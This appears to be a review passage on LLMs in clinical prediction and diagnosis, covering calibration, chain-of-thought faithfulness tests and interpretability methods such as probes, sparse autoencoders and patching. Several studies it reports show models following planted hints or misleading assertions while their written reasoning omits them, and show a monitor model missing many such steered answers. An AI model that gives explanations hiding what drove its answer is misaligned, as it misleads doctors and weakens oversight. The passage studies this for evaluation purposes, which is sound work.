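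With 10 training patients, both LLMs beat every conventional model on all three tasks, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94. With 20, they still beat them all on sepsis and gastric cancer. The advantage came from the LLMs' medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the tests with codes, rescaled the values and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1, the LLMs did no better than the conventional models. An LLM has already learned that a high lactate level is a bad sign in sepsis, whereas in a regression that relationship has to be estimated from ten patients, perhaps two of whom died.

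This is a real use for LLMs, for example in rare diseases. But Bigan and Dufour, who both work at a company called TinyPred, did not test an obvious readable alternative, a published point score. Such scores also contain medical knowledge from elsewhere, need no local patient data, and already exist for sepsis. The study therefore shows only that LLMs beat models that start with no medical knowledge.

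### Whether a predicted risk can be taken literally

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would not change, but doctors who treat everyone above a fixed risk would treat fewer people. The model also needs good calibration for such decisions, meaning that about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome.

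In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant to estimate the probability of death in hospital for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. They gave it 18 facts about each patient and used four different prompts. The LLM ranked patients by risk about equally well under every prompt, with an AUROC between 0.861 and 0.874. A boosted-tree model trained on 1,016 other patients at the same hospitals had an AUROC of 0.913. The LLM's probabilities changed much more between prompts than its ranking did. The table shows what would have happened if doctors had used a probability of 50% as the threshold for an alarm.

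| Prompt | AUROC | Deaths flagged | Survivors falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.874 | 97% | 44% |
| With examples of past patients | 0.861 | 99% | 62% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 90% | 35% |
| With examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.864 | 90% | 33% |

All the example patients had died, which may explain why examples alone produced so many false alarms. But even without examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced false alarms from 44% to 35% of survivors. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt once, with all the patients in a single table, so part of this difference may be variation between runs. A doctor asking about one patient at a time might also get different numbers.

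Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, but their figures show that the LLM's estimates were too high on average. Under the plain prompt, about 54% of patients received a probability of at least 50%, so the average prediction was at least 27%, although only 20% of patients died. The same calculation gives an average of at least 22% for every other prompt.

GPT-5.5 Thinking did better on this point in the study by Ay and colleagues. Its estimates from first-day data were about right on average. By the fifth day they were somewhat high, with a predicted risk of 40% corresponding to an actual risk of about 32%. When the researchers repeated the same prompt for 20 patients, the estimates differed by an average of 3.9 percentage points. They didn't vary the wording, so we can't tell whether this newer model is also less sensitive to the prompt. The model gave a "low" risk to between 3%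 and 12% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. This was because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall, including those who stayed well.

Bigan and Dufour got probabilities from an LLM in another way, by having it answer "survives" or "dies" and using the probability it assigned to the word. Nearly all of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they were very badly calibrated. A correction fitted to the few training patients reduced the overall error to about that of the best uncorrected conventional models.

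Regressions can be badly calibrated too, especially at a new hospital. But if a regression overestimates everyone's risk, the hospital can lower the starting value β₀ and leave the other weights alone. A correction to an LLM's risk estimates that works for one prompt may fail for the next, unless the LLM only collects the facts and a conventional calculator works out the risk.

### Diagnosis from a written case

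DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, is one of the few readable tools for open-ended diagnosis. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, published in 2025, reports that its knowledge base covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points linking them. The links record roughly how often a finding occurs in a disease and how strongly it suggests that disease. A doctor enters the patient's findings from a fixed vocabulary, and DXplain ranks the diseases by how well they fit, adjusting somewhat for how common each one is. The doctor can see which findings support a suggestion.

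The 2025 study compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult unpublished cases, which could not have been in the LLMs' training data. Each system could list up to 25 possible diagnoses. When the input included laboratory results, the correct diagnosis was on DXplain's list in 72% of cases, on ChatGPT-4's in 64% and on Gemini's in 58%. Without laboratory results, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gap between 72% and 64% is only three patients. At least one of the LLMs listed the correct diagnosis in 44% of the cases that DXplain missed.

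In 2024, a program from the 1980s was competitive with two well-known LLMs. People had to translate each case into the program's vocabulary, whereas the LLMs could read an ordinary description. Both LLMs are now long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports much stronger results. In part of the study, doctors rated diagnoses for 76 emergency department cases without knowing whether a person or the model had made them. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for experienced physicians. The model's lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available.

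The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, and current LLMs are much more capable. The study by Brodeur and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, appeared as a preprint in December 2024. They call for trials with patients, and Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, cautions that the findings do not mean AI systems are ready to practise medicine. In these cases, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with doctors, not with a program such as DXplain. But an LLM that outperforms experienced physicians would probably also outperform DXplain, which did only slightly better than ChatGPT-4. For diagnosis from free text, the accuracy lost by insisting on a readable tool is therefore probably large and growing.

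Results on written cases may still overstate how well LLMs would do with patients, because someone has already asked the questions and recorded the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on triage, where a nurse rates a patient's urgency from 1 to 5. It measures how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models agree with the correct rating, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On complete records, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.701 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.592.

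The researchers then revealed conversations between nurses and patients a few turns at a time and let each model choose when to answer. On 50 conversations, the best model, the open Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, while three emergency clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943. Most models answered earlier than the clinicians did. In a separate test, deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed the models' accuracy, so the models apparently relied on the complaint the patient mentioned first.

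An LLM wrote these 50 conversations, so they may differ from real ones, but the clinicians' scores show that they contained enough information to get the rating right. The models also didn't improve significantly when they were given more of a second set of 50 conversations, written by clinicians. Srirag and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in their main tests, and switching it on generally didn't help.

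### Right on average, wrong for this patient

Of 76 cases, o1-preview diagnosed 67.1% correctly or nearly correctly and got the other 25 wrong. A doctor who knows this still can't tell whether the next diagnosis will be wrong. A model's stated confidence may not help much. In the study by Ay and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Thinking's stated confidence averaged about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

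A good written justification is also not a reliable sign of an accurate model. In the study by Rajabnia and colleagues, two gastroenterologists rated the reasons that five LLMs gave for 100 patients. Their ratings put Gemini 2.5 Flash second, although it had the lowest accuracy, and GPT-5 fourth, although it had the highest. This is weak evidence, because the doctors knew which model had written each justification and the doubts about the study's labels apply here too.

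Two models can be similarly accurate without using the same information. Kuo and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant to rank its 18 inputs by importance. It ranked the patient's best movement response near the top, while SHAP ranked it near the bottom for the boosted trees. Accuracy figures can't show whether the two models used that input differently or whether the LLM's ranking failed to describe how it made its predictions.

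Comparisons of accuracy also usually measure the tool alone, although a doctor may correct some of its errors. Suppose an opaque tool gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients, and the doctor catches 2 of its 20 errors, leaving 18. A readable tool gives the right answer for only 75, but the doctor can check its reasons and catches 10 of its 25 errors, leaving 15. The numbers of errors caught are invented, and a real doctor might catch no more with the readable tool, in which case the opaque one would be better.

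## Tests of whether an LLM's written reasoning drives its answer

A doctor can spot medical mistakes in an LLM's written reasoning by reading it, but neither reading it nor scoring its quality shows whether it led to the answer.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and the clinical reasoning of ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, which doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. Reasoning scored well if it cited the patient's data and resembled an expert panel's reasoning. A model that had recognised the disease by a shortcut could still write such reasoning, and a model with the wrong diagnosis could hardly match the panel, so the correlation would be high whether or not the models used shortcuts.

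Human ratings have the same limit. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated GPT-5 the most accurate (4.0 out of 5) and Gemini the least (3.5), while the lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand and GPT-5's the hardest. The paper calls the physicians' ratings a measure of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the text, so they could judge its medical content but not what had caused the answer.

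In perturbation tests, researchers look directly for what causes the answer. They change something in the question or the written reasoning, then record whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the change.

### Four conditions for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation. In the earlier example, the LLM cites the 76-year-old's risk factors but is repeating the apixaban on her medication list.

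Causal relevance requires each written step to affect the answer. If someone changed "she has hypertension" to "she does not have hypertension" in the reasoning and the advice stayed the same, that step would fail the test. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning rather than from something else, such as the medication list. Completeness requires the reasoning to include every critical cause, so it would have to mention the apixaban. Soundness requires the steps to be logically and medically correct.

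Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. Written reasoning can accurately report a bad argument, so it seems better to treat soundness as a separate virtue. A doctor can also check soundness by reading, whereas checking the other conditions takes an experiment.

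Many researchers assume that the conditions hold. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, 217 of the 1,000 papers (about 22%) depended on a faithful chain of thought. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers (40%). The overall share did not decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

### Where the tests came from

The medical studies borrow their designs from three earlier papers, which Barez and colleagues summarise. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models then often chose that option on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their chains of thought, the models never mentioned the position and instead argued for whichever answer they had chosen.

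In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. In one case they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The step evidently wasn't needed, probably because the model had memorised the fact.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length. They added a hint such as "the answer is C" to questions and checked how often the written reasoning mentioned the hint when a model used it. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It depends heavily on the test, since another team found 59% for DeepSeek-R1. That team found only 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, so training a model to reason may make its explanations more likely to mention what influenced its answer.

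### Deleting the findings that a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues gave their three models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered with up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. GPT-5 changed its answer after 10% of these removals, Gemini after 11% and Claude after 12%.

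The researchers changed the question and let the model write new reasoning, although the paper describes this as removing reasoning steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, describes it the same way. The test can show that an answer depends on a phrase in the question, but not that it depends on the reasoning.

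Some of the phrases were also redundant. In the published example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large pockets of microbes, which together suggest a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" removes almost no information, because the next sentence mentions several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

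The stroke score would do even worse on this test. Deleting any one of the 76-year-old's risk factors still leaves her with at least the 2 points needed for treatment, so the advice never changes. None of her risk factors would count as causal, although the score uses all of them. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Deleting several findings at once would be a better test, as would recording the probability of each answer, which can fall even when the answer stays the same.

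Removals lowered GPT-5's overall accuracy from 92% to 90%, although Afolabi and colleagues also argue that removals helped more often than they hurt. Among the questions that GPT-5 first got wrong, 31% of removals led to the right answer, while among those it first got right, 5% led to a wrong one. Accuracy still fell because GPT-5 had first got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

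Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026). They asked GPT-4o-mini and five open models, including MedGemma-27B, to answer 150 exam questions and name the key clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. The researchers took this difference as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts.

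A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, just as the 76-year-old has more points than she needs. Chance may also explain some of the changes. OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unedited question. If the deletion test used the same random sampling, its 28% rate of changed answers may have had little to do with the deletions. It is also unclear what the researchers deleted in some cases. In their worked example, GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome, which it inferred and which does not appear in the case as printed.

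Bolla and colleagues also found that two models agreed on 81% of answers on average but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found no consistent pattern in the reasoning that LLMs wrote for clinically similar cases, although their diagnoses were good. These results give some reason to suspect that the written reasoning doesn't drive the answers, but good doctors can also reach the same diagnosis from different findings.

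### Editing the clinical facts and the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, using 13 kinds of edit to the questions and 17 to the reasoning. The edits to questions included changing a patient's age or sex, replacing "reports" with "does not report", and swapping words such as "mild" and "severe".

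In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer was the same.

After edits to age, sex, negation or severity, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The reasoning reflected the change and the answer changed in only 2.9%. These figures cover 11 open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights, which are small by current standards. They exclude GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the researchers had saved only the answers.

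The unchanged answers prove little, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions judged the original answer still defensible, or at worst ambiguous, in 98.5% of them. Many of the edits may also not have needed mentioning. A good explanation of which drug treats a disease, for example, can leave out the patient's age if it makes no difference. The mountain sickness example is more serious, because the reasoning was about a different illness from the one in the question. The 72.9% figure doesn't separate errors like that from harmless omissions.

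*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used much more obvious edits, replacing the treatment in a piece of medical evidence with something else, in some cases an object such as a toaster. Models given the edited evidence rarely stated in their reasoning that the treatment was implausible.

Xu and colleagues came closer to testing what drives the answer by editing the reasoning. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, or changed a number, then had the model continue from the edited version. The median change in accuracy was about zero. But the model could still read the question, so it may have written the missing steps again. Accuracy could also stay the same while individual answers changed, if as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

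They also compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in nine open models and found that direct answers were more accurate by a median of only 0.4 percentage points. However, Llama-3.1-8B was 12 points less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B was 11 points less accurate. Unless answer-formatting problems caused these losses, the reasoning did affect these two models' answers and made them worse.

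Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not cause the answer. They consider "unfaithful" a stronger charge, meaning that the reasoning misdescribes what did cause the answer, and they don't make that charge. But under Barez and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness, decorative reasoning is unfaithful because it lacks causal relevance.

### Hints and misleading context

Adding a false hint avoids the problem of unchanged answers. If a model reliably switches to a wrong option after someone adds "the correct answer is B", the hint caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out a cause of the answer.

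When Afolabi and colleagues added wrong hints of this kind, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never acknowledged the hint in their explanations. Claude acknowledged it in 51% of cases, but chose the hinted option just as often in those cases as in the rest. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "according to the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements. They also asked the models for only two to four sentences of reasoning.

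They also repeated Turpin's position test, and it had little effect. After three examples with the answer at B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases where the right answer was elsewhere. Their explanations never mentioned position, but there was little influence to report. The examples may, however, have steered Gemini away from B, since its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was elsewhere and only 80% when it was at B. Weaker models may still be sensitive to position. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the options.

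The explanations in the hint test were part of the visible response. Many current models first write a longer chain of thought, which the user may not see. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (September 2026). They tested two open models whose full reasoning is visible (a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b) and GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is hidden. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. They used 1,153 of the questions to check whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

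| Model | Added sentence | Chose the wrong answer it supported | Responses that did not mention it | Wrong answer among those silent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | Made-up claim | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Made-up claim | 43% | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Made-up claim | 21% | 52% | 2% |
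| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% | 61% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the made-up claim did, and the responses mentioned it less often. When GPT-5.4 didn't mention a made-up claim, it had rarely adopted the wrong answer, but when it didn't mention an assertion, it usually had. A doctor who sees no mention of outside influence therefore can't tell whether the model was misled. The full reasoning of the two open models mentioned the added sentence much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases.

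GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. A mistaken diagnosis that colleagues have copied from note to note might therefore be more dangerous than a patient's wrong guess, though the study tested single sentences in exam questions, not real records.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a second LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers steered by something other than the clinical evidence. They set it to wrongly flag 5% of the cases without such steering. It caught 78% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b when it read the full reasoning, and 23% when it read only the responses. From responses alone, it caught at most 32% for any model. The 78% is probably optimistic, because it relied on instructions that the researchers wrote after studying the same data. Without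 those instructions, it caught 46%.

### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They call reasoning that omits a hint incomplete rather than unfaithful. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness. But Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether reasoning that omits a hint affects the answer.

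The experiments used general-knowledge questions and mostly small open models from the Llama and Gemma families. In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots in cases where a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

Another test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the same with the hint added. If pₕ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

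direct effect = average of pₕ(xₕ, c) − pₕ(x, c)

indirect effect = average of pₕ(x, cₕ) − pₕ(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the hint and put it below a question without the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more probable, the reasoning must have carried the hint's influence, even though it never mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect.

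Linzmayer and Elhadad did something similar with 40 medical chains of thought from the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, all of which had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They moved longer and longer pieces of each chain to the question without that sentence. The wrong answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the chain after a made-up claim, and about 70% of the way through after a bare assertion. They did not compare these chains with ordinary reasoning, in which models may also settle on an answer late.

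Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question. Across 16 answers, Gemma-3-4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Sampling more answers made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markings.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that chains of thought have no effect on the answer, but they are less reassuring for a doctor. When a hint affects the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, the doctor sees a suggestion presented as an independent medical argument. In the apixaban example, the cited risk factors might have contributed to the advice, but the doctor still wouldn't know to check the medication list. Doctors also usually read only one answer rather than 16.

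### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

Barez and colleagues don't want people to stop using chains of thought. They accept that a doctor can check textbook reasons for a diagnosis even if the model reached it by recalling a similar case, though they warn that such reasons could create too much trust and hide systematic errors. Finding out whether these reasons make doctors more accurate requires experiments on clinicians. An incomplete chain can also help a program monitor an LLM for misbehaviour, as long as the chain contains some sign of the problem.

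Written steps are also more likely to matter when a task is too hard for the model to do without them. A model may have memorized which drug prevents mountain sickness, but it might need written steps to work out a dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs. If so, tests on exam questions understate how much the reasoning matters in difficult cases. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often on hard questions, but they had only 23 hard questions, and answers to hard questions are probably less stable anyway.

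Better performance with reasoning would not prove that the content of the steps matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. They recommend testing faithfulness task by task.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Providers of the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought and show users only the response, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. Outside researchers therefore can't delete a step from the original reasoning or move part of it to another question. They also can't assume that something missing from the summary was missing from the reasoning. In the two open models that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, the full reasoning usually mentioned the misleading sentence even when the response did not.

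Researchers could ask the model to write its reasoning in the response and then edit that text themselves, but the hidden reasoning may already have determined the answer.

A hospital could still test the explanations by changing the question. It could enter the same case with and without a wrong diagnosis from an earlier note, or with a different sex or race, and run each version many times to allow for random variation. If the advice reliably changes and the visible text doesn't mention the reason, the explanation that doctors receive is incomplete, whatever the hidden reasoning contains. This is a realistic worry, since studies that steer a model's internal representation of race have found effects that its reasoning omits. But these tests cover only the influences that someone thinks to vary, so passing them can't show that an explanation is complete.

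Doctors can also ask an LLM what would have changed its answer, then test the reply. If the reply is that slightly worse kidney function would have changed its advice, the doctor can enter the new value in a fresh conversation and see whether the advice changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when researchers asked leading models for a change to the input that would alter their prediction, the proposed change nearly always worked but was far larger than necessary. When researchers asked for the smallest such change, the models usually proposed one too small to alter the prediction. With the stroke score, a doctor can work out from the points exactly what would change the result.

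## Methods for inspecting the inside of an LLM

Researchers with access to an LLM's activations (its internal numbers) can look for influences that the model doesn't mention. In the example of the 76-year-old, the LLM cites her risk factors but is really repeating the apixaban on her medication list. A simple classifier could show that the activations contain information about apixaban. Researchers would need to experiment on the network to show that this information affects the advice, and finding the route from the medication list to the answer would take much more work.

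### Looking for a known fact

To build a probe for apixaban, researchers would run the LLM on a few thousand notes, half of which mention the drug, and record the activations at one layer. They would then train a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict from the activations alone whether a note mentions the drug. If the classifier predicts this accurately on new notes, that layer contains information about apixaban.

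A probe may detect information that the LLM doesn't use. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that detecting information inside a network doesn't explain how the network uses it to produce an output. An LLM that has read a note will encode much of it, including facts that never affect the answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may sit at another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

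A difference-of-means direction is even easier to compute. Researchers average the activations over notes that mention apixaban, average them over similar notes that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 0), the direction would be (0, 2, 1). They can then steer the LLM by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it reads a new note. If the advice shifts towards anticoagulants, they have evidence that the direction can affect the advice, which a probe could not have provided. But unless the two sets of notes match closely, the direction will partly stand for atrial fibrillation or a history of clots, since most people who take apixaban have one of these conditions.

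### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-of-means directions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of units, called features, which people try to name afterwards. It may have tens of thousands or even millions of features, but only a few are active at a time.

Let h be the LLM's activations for one token at one layer. The autoencoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Each feature has its own fixed direction, and the autoencoder adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths to get a reconstruction ĥ. In a common version, training minimises the average of

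‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much sparsity matters. Suppose that h is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder has features for fever, with direction (1, 0), for rash, with direction (0, 1), and for measles, with direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
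| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Fever at 3, rash at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Measles at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measles at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Training favours a single measles feature, at slightly less than its full strength, over separate features for fever and rash. But the LLM may have represented fever and rash separately and never combined them into a diagnosis. Both descriptions can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one matches the LLM.

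### Recovering, naming and using features

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found they had to separate four kinds of success, none of which guarantees the others. An autoencoder may recover structure that is really in the activations, people may describe one of its features correctly, the feature may be part of the mechanism by which the LLM reaches its answer, or the feature may simply be useful for some task.

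Nobody knows the true features of an LLM, so researchers can directly measure how many an autoencoder recovers only on artificial data, where they know the features. In one such experiment, an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the 128 known features when it kept the 20 strongest features for each input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

Features can also be unreliable in real models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features stayed active in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When the autoencoders kept 32 features per token, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time. With 128, this fell to 49.7%, although the reconstructions became more accurate. Some rare features may track wording rather than meaning, and those should change when the wording does. Still, a feature for a rare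 disease would be a poor basis for an explanation if it stopped being active when a colleague phrased the same note differently.

People or another LLM usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This is weak evidence on its own, because a feature active in ten passages about measles may respond to any childhood rash. A good test would include passages about chickenpox. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe experiments in which autoencoder features from networks with randomised weights scored about as well for interpretability, in several settings, as features from trained networks. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps hardly changed when they randomised a network.

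An inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing. A general feature for anticoagulants may not activate on a note about apixaban because a more specific apixaban feature activates instead. Someone who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the LLM had ignored the drug.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a hospital only wants to detect something it can already name, a probe on the raw activations may work as well as a sparse autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two classification studies that seem to disagree. Gallifant and colleagues got better results from autoencoder features than from the raw activations of Gemma models, but their raw baseline used only the last token of each text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a raw baseline that used all the tokens, and the autoencoder's apparent advantage shrank. The studies differ in other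 ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

In one steering test, simple directions worked much better than autoencoder features. Researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reply in a chosen language and scored the replies for both language and relevance. Across 32 languages, a difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on raw activations and 42.3 when computed on autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, partly because autoencoders were available only for some layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

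Editing autoencoder features can also produce large gains, but their size can depend on the prompt. In one study of Gemma-2-2B, strengthening features related to sentiment raised the model's score for classifying film reviews from 45.3 to 82.5 out of 100 under one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 under another. Switching from the first prompt to the second would have raised the score more than editing the features under the first.

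Sparse autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows what to look for. In the pneumonia project, no one would have thought to build a probe for "asthma lowers the risk of death". A list of features might contain such a surprise, which researchers could then test with simpler tools. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend roughly this approach.

### Patching, and an edit that misleads

Activation patching tests whether some part of the network can change the answer. Researchers run the LLM on two notes that differ only in whether they list apixaban. They then run it again on the note without apixaban, but replace some of the activations with those copied from the run on the other note. If the LLM now gives the advice it gave for the note with apixaban, the copied activations can produce that advice.

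By repeating patching at different layers, researchers can find roughly where a model handles a kind of information. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* used patching and three other methods on five LLMs and found that Llama3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Knowing where this happens would not tell a doctor how the model used the knowledge.

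A successful patch can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. In clinical terms, suppose a network has only three activations, and its output, the strength of its advice to anticoagulate, is the sum of the second and third.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note with apixaban | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
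| Note without apixaban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Note without apixaban, after the patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Normally, the third number causes the entire difference in output. The first number also registers apixaban but doesn't affect the output. Suppose researchers patch along a direction that weights the first and second numbers equally. The notes differ by 2 in the first number and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 1 to each. This moves information from the first number into the second, which the network wasn't using for these notes. The output rises to 1, exactly as it would if the researchers had found the mechanism, even though the normal route through the third number hasn't changed.

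Patching either number alone would leave the output at 0, which would expose the mistake. The example shows that this error is possible, but not how often it happens in real LLMs. Patching can also lead to the opposite error, because blocking a route that the model normally uses may change nothing if another route carries the same information.

If researchers edit a feature in a sparse autoencoder and replace the model's activations h with the reconstruction, the output may change because the reconstruction was imperfect rather than because of the edit. They can avoid this by adding only the edited feature's change to h, but they may still push the network into a state it would never normally reach. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that steering usually needs unnaturally strong features to have a visible effect, and often breaks the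 model. In one case, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude until the model identified itself as the bridge.

### Tracing the route to a diagnosis

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the steps between an LLM's prompt and its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Besides attention, each layer of an LLM has a part that processes the information at each token separately. The transcoder learns to imitate this part's output with a small number of active features. Researchers then replace the part with the transcoder to get a replacement model that is easier to read.

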